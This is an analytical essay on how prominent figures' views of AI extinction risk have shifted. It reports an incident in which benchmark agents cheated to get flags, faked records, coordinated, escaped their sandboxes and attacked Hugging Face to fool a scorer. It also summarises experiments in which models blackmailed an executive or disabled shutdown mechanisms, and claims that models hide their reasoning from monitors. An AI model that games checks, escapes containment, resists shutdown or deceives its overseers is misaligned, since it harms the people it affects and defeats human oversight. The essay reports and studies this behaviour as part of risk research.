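He has also changed what he says about how well developers can control language models. In the 2023 talk he called the models uncontrollable, said that nobody could make them reliably factual or non-toxic, and gave this as a reason to replace them. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, which he cited as a reason not to fear them.

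### Mathematics and software

In Seoul, LeCun said that language models do well at mathematics and programming because both consist of predictable sequences, Nam reports. This explains only part of their success, because the proof of a famous open problem is hardly predictable from earlier text. Models also do well in these fields because a computer can check their results. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand, and a checking program rejects every wrong one, then 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct proof. Progress in robotics is slower because failed attempts at a physical task, such as washing dishes, can break things that cost money to replace.

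Either way, LeCun's exemption covers much of what the safety advocates are worried about. An AI that is good at software can look for weaknesses in other people's computers and help write the next AI, and it doesn't need a robot body to do either. Hinton mentioned the second ability when he warned of recursive self-improvement. LeCun thinks better safeguards can contain the hacking risk, according to Jo, but he can no longer argue that AI lacks the relevant skill.

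### Whether his conclusion depends on his predictions

LeCun's views about the wish to dominate and about jet engines don't depend on his being right about language models. They concern intelligent machines in general, which he expects people to build. *Munk AI debate* made a similar point against him and Mitchell, that the timing of human-level AI has little to do with whether it is an existential threat. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would deny that it was an existential threat.

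His low estimate for the near future is more fragile. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that language models become powerful enough to take over within ten years, and a 1% chance that they would do so if they could. These numbers are only illustrative, but together they give

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If new models convince him that the first event is certain, his estimate of the risk rises from 0.01% to 1%, though he has learned nothing new about whether machines want power. That is well above the 0.025% at which the safety law in the Bengio example became worth passing.

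The guardrails also exist only in the kind of AI that LeCun wants to build. If he is right that language models will stall, companies will have to adopt something like his design to go further, and they may get its guardrails along with it. If he is wrong, the first superhuman AI could be a language model with no separate objective and none of these guardrails. LeCun himself says that nobody can ensure a system acts safely unless it can predict the consequences of its actions. He thinks today's language models can't do this reliably, so he can call them harmless only because he also considers them weak.

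## Whether rogue-agent incidents and experiments are evidence of danger

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI's language models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree more about why the agents did this than about what they did. Hinton sees the attack as an early case of what he has been warning about, while LeCun blames the people who set up the test.

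### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards because a test shows little about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack.

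Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and then got onto the internet.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, the nonprofit that had interviewed Hinton in 2024, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents gave each other assignments. Some ran experiments that would probably make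 them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

Most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had obtained by cheating. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would disqualify them for how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. OpenAI (2026) had initially said, on 21 July, that the models were looking for test solutions.

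People were slow to understand what was happening. An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what the messages meant. They repaired the system and restarted the tests. Hugging Face's own AI monitoring helped it notice the intrusion, and its analysts reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later.

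Much is still unknown. The investigators couldn't run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded three questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI has partly answered the first, finding that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced it.

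### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He doesn't seem to have given a percentage. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) shows that the estimate linked to his resignation, more than 10% within ten years, came from Evan Hubinger's reply.

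Hubinger also wrote that he thought "the risk from present models is low", NDTV reported. He was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves, so he wasn't claiming that agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could kill everybody. The attack supports an estimate like his only if whatever went wrong in July would also go wrong in a much stronger system.

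### Experiments on misbehaving models

Yoshua Bengio bases part of his case on laboratory experiments. In an October 2025 Wall Street Journal interview, summarised in Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, he cited recent experiments in which AI systems chose to cause a person's death rather than abandon their goals.

That matches a result in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch, Hubinger and colleagues published at Anthropic in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen, and the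 model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most models cancelled it in at least some runs.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of easy problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models disabled the shutdown mechanism, in some conditions up to 97% of the time, and some did so even when instructed not to interfere.

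Critics call such scenarios contrived. Lynch and colleagues put the affair and the planned replacement together in a handful of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. The setup resembles the plot of a thriller, and language models' training data includes many thrillers, so the model may have been continuing a familiar story. The shutdown experiment may have been ambiguous, since the models had orders both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated it in July 2025 and told OpenAI's models clearly that allowing shutdown came first, the models complied.

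Lynch and colleagues agreed that their scenarios were artificial and said they knew of no such case in real use. They wanted to find the behaviour before companies gave models more freedom. They also checked whether the model was merely playing along. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested, so the blackmail wasn't just a response to an obvious test. But a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in the laboratory than it is.

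The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger answer to the critics than any of the experiments, because nobody wrote a plot for those agents and the servers they broke into were real. But like the blackmail scenario, the test left the agents no acceptable way to succeed. OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. This makes the behaviour easier to explain but not much less worrying, since customers will also give agents jobs that turn out to be impossible.

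### What Hinton gets right and wrong

Hinton told the Atlantic in September that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to deceive human researchers, Ma reported. The transcripts support the claim about collaboration but offer much less support for the claim about deceiving people. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, and at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

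Other incidents fit Hinton's description better. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board, and posed as one of its administrators. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Moody nevertheless objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides the decisions of the people who built and ran it.

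The best evidence for Hinton's view supports his argument that control is a useful subgoal for almost any task. The July agents had a narrow goal, but OpenAI says some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. This behavior didn't require the instinct for dominance that LeCun says machines lack.

The agents' behaviour also casts doubt on LeCun's claim that a robot sent for coffee has no reason to stay switched on after delivering it. The agents had in effect finished their task, but they carried on for days because they weren't sure anyone would accept the result. A machine that aims to be certain it has succeeded may never treat its task as finished.

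The evidence lends less support to the fear that AI will fight to preserve itself. Some agents ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. That is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-preservation, though a group of agents that will sacrifice its members isn't obviously easier to control.

### What LeCun gets right and wrong

LeCun told Fortune that the incidents were "totally preventable". Constantin quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

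He has good evidence for the complaint about engineering. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and missed the warning signs in May. If the staff who repaired the system in July had understood what the messages were, they could have stopped the tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

His claim that the agents did what they were asked is much weaker. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours quickly took part. One of them reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI said that "no human directed" the agents' actions.

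LeCun might mean that the agents did what their training had rewarded, regardless of their instructions. That is closer to the truth, because OpenAI's training had reinforced cheating. But he would then agree with Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have long argued that developers reward something other than what they intend. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without changing what it tries to do.

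### Real harms without extinction

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who helped develop modern machine learning, also blames the engineers. He compared OpenAI's test to letting explosions happen in a chemical plant to see how bad they get, which he said chemical engineers would never do. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for Libération, Cerf (2026) asked whether the attack was only "fear marketing" or raised new issues about recent models. Jordan said it was both, "but above all, these are bad engineering practices".

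Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He describes Hinton as arguing that people have worked out how the brain learns, can reproduce this in silicon and copy it as often as they like, and that the copies' pooled knowledge then grows into a superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. But copying weights is routine, and Hinton's main claim in 2023 was that neural networks may learn better than brains do, not that they reproduce how brains learn. Jordan's doubts are more reasonable about the last step, from shared knowledge to superintelligence.

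Jordan also said that young researchers who resign claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options. That was not true of Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested.

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, was kinder to Coxon. He defended Coxon against false rumours about his career and welcomed his account of what people inside the laboratories think, but he distinguished what Coxon was in a position to know from speculation. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus argued that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

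Marcus is right that people don't need to believe AI will cause human extinction to worry about what happened in July. A company would want better safeguards against an agent that steals its passwords even if superintelligence were impossible.

But whether Jordan and Marcus can treat extinction as a separate subject depends on what caused the attack. If the sandbox was the whole problem, they can, because a better sandbox would solve it and the incident is very little evidence about extinction. If training gave the agents aims that nobody intended, separating the two dangers is harder, because the same kind of training could do that to a system no sandbox can hold. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although knowing that would help most here.

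### What each reading predicts

If LeCun is right, incidents should become rarer as engineers learn from them, even while models improve. They should instead become harder to prevent if Hinton is right, because a smarter agent finds loopholes that its designers missed.

So far, the evidence slightly favors Hinton. After July, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and spent more on monitoring its agents' reasoning. Agents escaped again in September, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades were insufficient. Other laboratories have had such incidents too. By early August, Meta had become the third major laboratory to admit to one, after OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

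However, two months is a short time to rebuild a company's security, and LeCun could say that the new sandboxes were also badly designed. OpenAI attributed two further incidents, at outside firms that test its models, to both the test setup and the models' growing abilities, an explanation that partly supports each side.

Counting incidents won't settle how dangerous agents are, because companies are running far more of them than before. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agents, 1% of them try to escape, and 1% of those attempts succeed, which makes one escape. A year later it runs 100,000 agents and 1% still try, but better engineering has cut the success rate to 0.2%, which makes two escapes. The number of escapes has doubled, although each attempt was only a fifth as likely to succeed.

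The number of reported incidents also depends on what companies disclose, so it could rise partly because companies have become more honest. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki takeover for months before it became public.

LeCun and Hinton can also both explain almost any outcome. LeCun can blame any escape on a leaky sandbox, which is true by definition, and Hinton can say that an agent that failed to escape wasn't clever enough yet. Testing their views would require varying the agent and the sandbox separately.

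Two experiments could help show whether engineers can keep AI models contained. The first is to put successive models in the same sandbox, with the same tasks, and record how many try to escape and how many succeed. If newer models try less often, training is improving their behaviour, which would be good news under any theory of the risk. If they try as often and succeed more, containment has to improve just to keep escapes from rising. The second is to keep the model fixed and improve the sandbox. A large fall in escapes would support LeCun's view about that model, and repeating the test with stronger models would show whether the engineers were keeping up. Companies probably have some of this information already, but outsiders can't make these comparisons from the incidents companies have published.

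Researchers also need to know why agents attempt such actions. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of rogue-agent incidents, The Decoder reported. If investigators traced the July attack to particular training rewards, and the behaviour stopped once OpenAI removed them, LeCun's confidence in engineering would look much better founded. If the behaviour came back in a different form, Yudkowsky's claim that training doesn't reliably instil the intended goal would be harder to dismiss.

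Even a clear success at one laboratory would not be enough to show that such incidents are preventable, as LeCun claims. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones that anyone can download, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face, so everyone who runs such agents would have to prevent incidents. If 100 organisations each have a 99% chance of containing their agents for a year, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most of those failures might be no worse than July's, and people could learn from them. In their argument over jet engines and second tries, LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about whether that will stay true as the agents become more capable.

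## Whether the changes follow evidence or interest

Michael I. Jordan, who blamed bad engineering for the attack on Hugging Face, also dismisses the AI companies' calls for regulation. "It's theater," he told Cerf. If he is right, what company heads say about extinction follows their business plans. The six people whose views changed or stayed the same mostly give other reasons for their positions.

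### The reasons they gave

The figures' reasons for changing their estimates fall into five groups: surprise at what AI models could do; arguments they read or worked out; misbehaviour by AI systems; the conduct of companies, governments and the public; and personal or family feeling.

| Person | Change | Main reason given | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Expected smarter-than-human AI much sooner (2023) | Surprise at the models | His argument that digital networks share knowledge better than brains do |
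| Bengio | Expected human-level AI much sooner and turned to safety (2023) | Surprise at the models | Reading about AI safety; love for his family |
| Yudkowsky | Called for a worldwide ban (2023) | Conduct: people outside the industry took the danger seriously | None that was new |
| Altman | Played down AGI (2024–25), then called for limits (2026) | Conduct: people adapted calmly to chatbots; later, misbehaviour and faster progress | Competition with China |
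| Musk | Grew more cheerful about similar odds | Conduct: nobody can stop the race | A personal decision to look on the bright side |
| LeCun | Expected human-level AI somewhat sooner | He doesn't seem to have given one | |

Misbehaviour by AI systems has changed fewer minds than its publicity suggests. Hinton and Bengio had both warned of the danger by May 2023, two years before Anthropic's blackmail experiment and three years before the attack on Hugging Face. They now cite such cases to support a view they already held. Of the six, only Altman changed course soon after an incident.

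### How much a new model should change an estimate

In May 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he had noticed, in which people who weren't worried about AI try a newly released, better model and become much more worried. He thought this was reasonable if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, but that anyone who had expected it should have been worried already.

Probability theory limits how far an expected event can raise an estimate. Suppose a person's estimate of the risk is *p*, and they think there is a probability *q* that a model as good as GPT-4 will appear by a certain date. Then

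*p* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀,

where *p*₁ is what their estimate will be if the model appears and *p*₀ is what it will be if it doesn't. Since *p*₀ can't be less than zero, *p*₁ can't be more than *p*/*q*. Someone who put the risk at 5% and was 90% sure that the model was coming can therefore go no higher than 5.6% when it arrives. Someone who gave the model only a 10% chance can go as high as 50%.

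Hinton and Bengio had good reason to revise their forecasts a lot, because neither had expected such rapid progress. Hinton told the New York Times that "a few people" had believed machines could get smarter than humans, but that he and most others had thought it was way off, DW reported. Bengio wrote that ChatGPT's mastery of language was "completely unexpected".

The earlier arrival of superintelligence would raise the risk only if people needed the lost time to make it safe. Bengio's reading mattered because it persuaded him that nobody yet knew how to control such a system.

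Yudkowsky was one of the few people who had expected such machines. AlphaGo and AlphaZero had surprised him earlier, and by 2022 he was so close to certain of disaster that his estimate could hardly rise. GPT-4 showed that he had underrated language models, but that mostly concerned which kind of system would become powerful, not whether one would. Given what he already believed, he was right not to become much more worried.

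Carlsmith also distinguished between what people believe and what feels real to them. He had expected language models to improve fast, yet when he tried the new ones, some part of him was still surprised. He compared this to soldiers who know before they leave that war is terrible and are shocked by it anyway. Part of Bengio's change looks similar. By his own account, he had understood the argument for loss of control in 2019 but had not taken in what it meant for his career. ChatGPT added nothing to that argument, so this part of his change was overdue.

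Some people can expect to become more worried without being inconsistent. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 10% chance that it destroys humanity if it comes. Their estimate is 8%, and it will probably rise, but only to 10%. Bigger increases should be rare. According to Carlsmith, a person at 1% should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. By the same rule, if LeCun's estimate were 0.01%, he would have to be at least 99% sure that no future evidence would bring him to 1%. That seems overconfident, given that his 2022 prediction about the limits of language models failed within about a year.

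This rule tests whether a person's estimates fit together over time, and someone can pass it with a badly wrong starting estimate. So Yudkowsky's consistency since 2022 is not evidence that his near-certainty was justified in the first place. Bengio thought that being certain of doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction were both incompatible with an open mind.

### The case for interest

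The rival explanation is that these warnings serve companies' interests, because a company that says its AI might overpower humanity is also telling investors and customers that it has built something extraordinary. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that sceptics have long seen such warnings as an attempt to make products "seem all-powerful", and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Jacob Coxon resigned.

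Warnings can also lead to regulation, which can protect large companies from small ones. Suppose a licence to train powerful models costs $50 million a year in testing and legal fees. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it on the licence, but a start-up with $40 million couldn't afford one. Rules could also restrict open models, which customers can download and run themselves. Jordan thinks businesses may abandon OpenAI and Anthropic for Chinese open models, and that the two companies could collapse as a result. If so, a law that treated open models as too dangerous to publish would benefit them greatly.

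Reassurance becomes more useful when a government is about to pass rules that would bind the leading companies too, or when investors start to wonder whether the product will stay legal. Jordan suggested that a publicly traded company could also use alarm to excuse a missed quarterly target, by telling shareholders it had been working to save humanity.

Self-interest could explain the changes without anyone lying. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the technology industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and has done it so well that the men now seem to believe it. Companies may also hire people who already believe it and promote those whose beliefs suit the business.

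However, if self-interest can explain both warnings and reassurance, it can explain any statement. To be testable, the theory has to predict when a person will warn and when they will reassure. It should also predict poorly when speaking harms the speaker's interests.

### People who gave something up

Hinton is a poor fit for the idea that AI warnings are advertising. If he had been promoting Google, he should have warned most while Google was paying him. He had begun to speak in March 2023, but said much more after he left. On the day his departure was reported, he wrote that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that "Google has acted very responsibly" (Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* reproduces the post). He was partly retiring anyway, so the sacrifice was modest, but he gained no obvious commercial advantage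 from saying publicly that his life's work might kill people.

Bengio now has a stake that he didn't have in 2023, because LawZero depends on governments and donors who think AI is dangerous and that he may be able to fix the problem. He has recently expressed alarm about the companies and optimism about his own method, which is what such donors would want to hear. That stake can't explain why he changed his mind, because he founded LawZero two years later, but it is a reason to check his optimism against the mathematics once he publishes it. Yudkowsky also has a stake, since he sells a book and relies on donations to his institute, but he had been warning about superintelligence for about twenty years before many people were listening.

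Coxon gave up more definite rewards. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his shares to vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he would gain if his warning made investors more excited about AI. However, he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to raise its share price. Mills adds that others who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested, so Jordan's complaint about painless resignations may apply to some of them.

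An act that requires sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than one that doesn't, because fewer insincere people would do it. Suppose one in a hundred researchers who are frightened would give up unvested shares to say so, but only one in ten thousand of those who aren't. Seeing someone do it should then multiply the odds that they are sincere by a hundred. A post that requires no sacrifice barely changes the odds. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and promised that the fear wasn't marketing. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected his post and others, asked whether he and his colleagues would give up their equity once Anthropic's shares went on sale. Coxon's resignation is imperfect evidence too, since it made him famous overnight, and some people would give up a lot of money for fame.

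### Altman and Musk

Interest explains Altman's views on regulation better than his views on danger. He published his 2015 warning about superhuman AI ten months before he helped found OpenAI, and long before it had anything to sell. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think humanity would go extinct. In 2024 OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, and in 2025 Altman called prior approval, which he had once recommended, disastrous. He became more reassuring as binding rules became more likely, as the interest theory predicts. Watching hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without disaster could also have reassured an honest person, but that wouldn't explain his reversal on licences for much stronger systems.

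The theory explains his alarm in autumn 2026 less well. A company preparing to sell shares normally avoids telling buyers that it may have to stop developing its main product. Jordan can reply that the alarm prepares an excuse for later. But OpenAI also paused training, and a pause gives competitors time to catch up, whatever its motives.

Musk's timing looks more self-interested. He signed the pause letter in the same year that he founded xAI, which could have caught up with its rivals if they had paused. He then sounded more optimistic while he was raising billions for the company. But he had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014, and if he had only wanted to please investors, he would presumably have stopped mentioning a 10 to 20% chance of annihilation. His financial interests may explain his support for a pause and his later change in tone, but they don't explain his estimate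 of the risk.

The heads of two of the companies that profit most from AI have played down its risks. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, supplies the chips, attacks the estimates. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, then OpenAI's biggest backer, said in June 2023 that he wasn't at all worried about AGI. Their statements rule out the simplest version of the theory that fear sells AI, in which the whole industry benefits from talk of doom and therefore encourages it. OpenAI and Anthropic could still be exaggerating, since Nvidia and Microsoft have other things to sell and more to lose from a frightened public.

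### LeCun's employers and his charge against effective altruists

LeCun's dismissal of the risk suited the company he worked for, Facebook (now Meta), which wanted less talk of extinction. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings when they first met in 2014, and brought several Facebook researchers with him, including LeCun. Meta later released its models openly and would have suffered from rules against doing so.

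Yann LeCun's doubts about language models went against Meta's interests, because Meta was spending billions on them. He is unlikely to have chosen his opinion on the danger to please his employer while publicly disparaging its main AI project. He also didn't become more worried after he left at the end of 2025, but this is weaker evidence of independence because he went straight to AMI Labs, which benefits from the belief that language models are a dead end. However, he had published the design behind AMI Labs in 2022, so the belief probably led to the company rather than the other way round.

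LeCun accuses his opponents of having interests of their own. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", making clear he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and effort into AI risk. He called the movement "super toxic". As evidence of its influence at Anthropic, he pointed out that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

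The charge has some merit. People who read the same essays, work for the same few organisations and marry one another tend to reach similar estimates, and ten such estimates are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Carlsmith, for example, did some of his work on AI risk for Open Philanthropy. But wanting to prevent extinction is an agenda only in the sense that wanting to prevent cancer is, and people usually join the movement's AI projects because the arguments already worry them. The charge also hardly applies to Hinton and Bengio, who changed their minds after decades in mainstream research.

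LeCun's explanation also conflicts with Jordan's. Jordan thinks the companies are cynical, whereas LeCun calls Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and says that effective altruists in the laboratories suffer from "paranoia", which implies that they mean what they say. LeCun also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

The public's reaction supports him on that point. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, citing the developers' own admissions as a reason. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that the founders volunteered these warnings and now seem baffled that people believed them. The backlash doesn't prove that the warnings weren't meant as marketing, since a campaign can fail, but it does make it less likely that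 a company would keep them up in late 2026 purely for commercial reasons. Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon is particularly hard to explain as advertising. As quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

### What they say in private

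Accounts of private fear within the companies count against the idea that the warnings are marketing, since people exaggerating for publicity should be calmer in private than in public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the worry common among her peers. Forlini also mentions a Financial Times report that staff at several laboratories have sought counselling or taken time off because of such fears.

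Most of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak. Employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to reply and more reason to fear that replying would make them look callous. Zeteo's list of nine people therefore shows that some insiders are sincerely afraid, but not how many. Coxon named no executives, so nobody can compare their private remarks with their public ones. Amodei, at least, was fairly open about his position. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that he publicly said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building.

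On 24 November Axios published a broader account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety and no longer understood how serious the danger was.

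These employees say leaders aren't frightened enough, whereas Coxon described leaders who are more frightened than they admit. Both may be right about different people, or about the same people, who could express fear in private and still approve the next training run. In either case, the staff seem more worried than their companies sound in official statements.

The description "too powerful to release" could still be advertising, although a company earns nothing from a model it can't sell, and anonymous sources get no fame for describing it. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. One would expect such replies both from careful companies and from companies that want to seem careful before regulators act.

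### What a motive can show

A speaker's motives matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. If the head of an AI company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, the warning should not change anyone's estimate. Someone who put the risk at 5% before hearing it should stay at 5%, not drop to 1% because the speaker is selling something. Even if Jordan's account of the industry is entirely true, it is a reason to ignore company heads, not to think AI is safe.

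Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but he could still be wrong. What he saw inside the laboratories may give him better information about current models, but neither he nor anyone else has experience of a superintelligence.

Motives matter much less when listeners can check a claim themselves. The employees who spoke to Mills said that training by reward teaches models to cheat, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Outside researchers with access to the models could test both claims without knowing who owns shares in which company. Until they get that access, the most useful statements are the ones that go against the speaker's interest. For example, Hubinger admitted that his employer has no plan, and LeCun conceded that language models are good at mathematics and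 software, even though his company would do better if they weren't.

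## Whether the camps have moved together or apart

In late 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all thought that machines able to threaten humanity were a long way off, and none of them was campaigning about the risk of extinction. Within months, Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds. In 2023 Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour that "my friend Yann LeCun" was saying one thing while he and Hinton were "saying the opposite".

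Since then the two sides have come to expect powerful AI at more similar dates, and some of the six now want similar policies. The two sides are no closer to agreeing on how likely AI is to end in disaster.

| Person | Late 2022 | Late 2026 | What changed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Smarter-than-human AI 30 to 50 years away | 10 to 20% risk; danger perhaps ten years away or less | Horizon, policy | Surprise at the models |
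| Bengio | Human-level AI 20 to 100 years away | No new figure since 20% in 2023; works on AI risk full time | Horizon, emphasis, policy | Surprise at the models |
| Yudkowsky | Near-certain of disaster, with no way out | Near-certain of disaster unless governments ban superintelligence | Policy | The public took the danger seriously |
| Altman | Worst case is "lights out for all of us"; no figure | Wants limits on superintelligence; still no figure | Horizon, emphasis, policy | Calm reaction to chatbots, then misbehaviour and faster progress |
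| Musk | AI is an existential threat that nobody will slow down | 10 to 20% risk; "Let's enjoy the ride" | Emphasis, policy | Nobody can stop the race |
| LeCun | No threat; human-level AI perhaps decades away | No threat; human-level AI perhaps a decade away | Horizon, slightly | None |

The positions for late 2022 are less certain than the later ones. Hinton and Bengio described their old forecasts in 2023, after abandoning them, and people who have changed their minds may exaggerate how far they moved. For the others, the table uses the nearest statements on record, which date from 2018 for Musk and mid-2023 for LeCun.

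### Probability

The camps moved apart in the first half of 2023, when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, and have stayed about as far apart since. None of the six has clearly revised a probability since 2023. Hinton and Musk repeat the same range, Bengio hasn't updated his figure, and Altman and Yudkowsky decline to give one. LeCun has offered only comparisons, first with an asteroid and later with nuclear war.

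These statements are too vague to show small changes, which wouldn't close the gap anyway. If LeCun's estimate was 0.01% and has since risen tenfold to 0.1%, Hinton's 10% is still a hundred times higher.

### Horizon

Bengio said his change of mind was mostly about timing. "Our horizon for risk just got much shorter," he told The New Yorker Radio Hour. He said that AI researchers had expected human-level intelligence in perhaps 50 years, and that something smarter than people might now arrive in as few as five.

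The others' dates have moved the same way, and the range has narrowed from most of a century to perhaps a decade, though they are not all forecasting the same event. Before ChatGPT, Bengio's own estimate ran from 20 to 100 years. By 2026 Altman thought early superintelligence was possible by the end of 2028, Hinton spoke of danger in ten years or less, and Musk doubted that people would be in control in ten years. Even LeCun, who expects the longest wait, said in 2024 that he didn't really disagree with Altman's forecast of six to nine years.

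Agreement about when AGI will arrive has done little to bring the two camps' risk estimates together, because they disagree mainly about what happens once it exists. Suppose an advocate thinks AGI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe and a sceptic thinks 0.1%. Both then raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 20% to 80%. The advocate's ten-year risk rises from 2% to 8%, and the sceptic's from 0.02% to 0.08%. Both estimates have quadrupled, but the advocate's is still a hundred times the sceptic's. Bringing them closer would take evidence about how very capable machines behave, and progress in capability is mostly evidence about how soon such machines will arrive.

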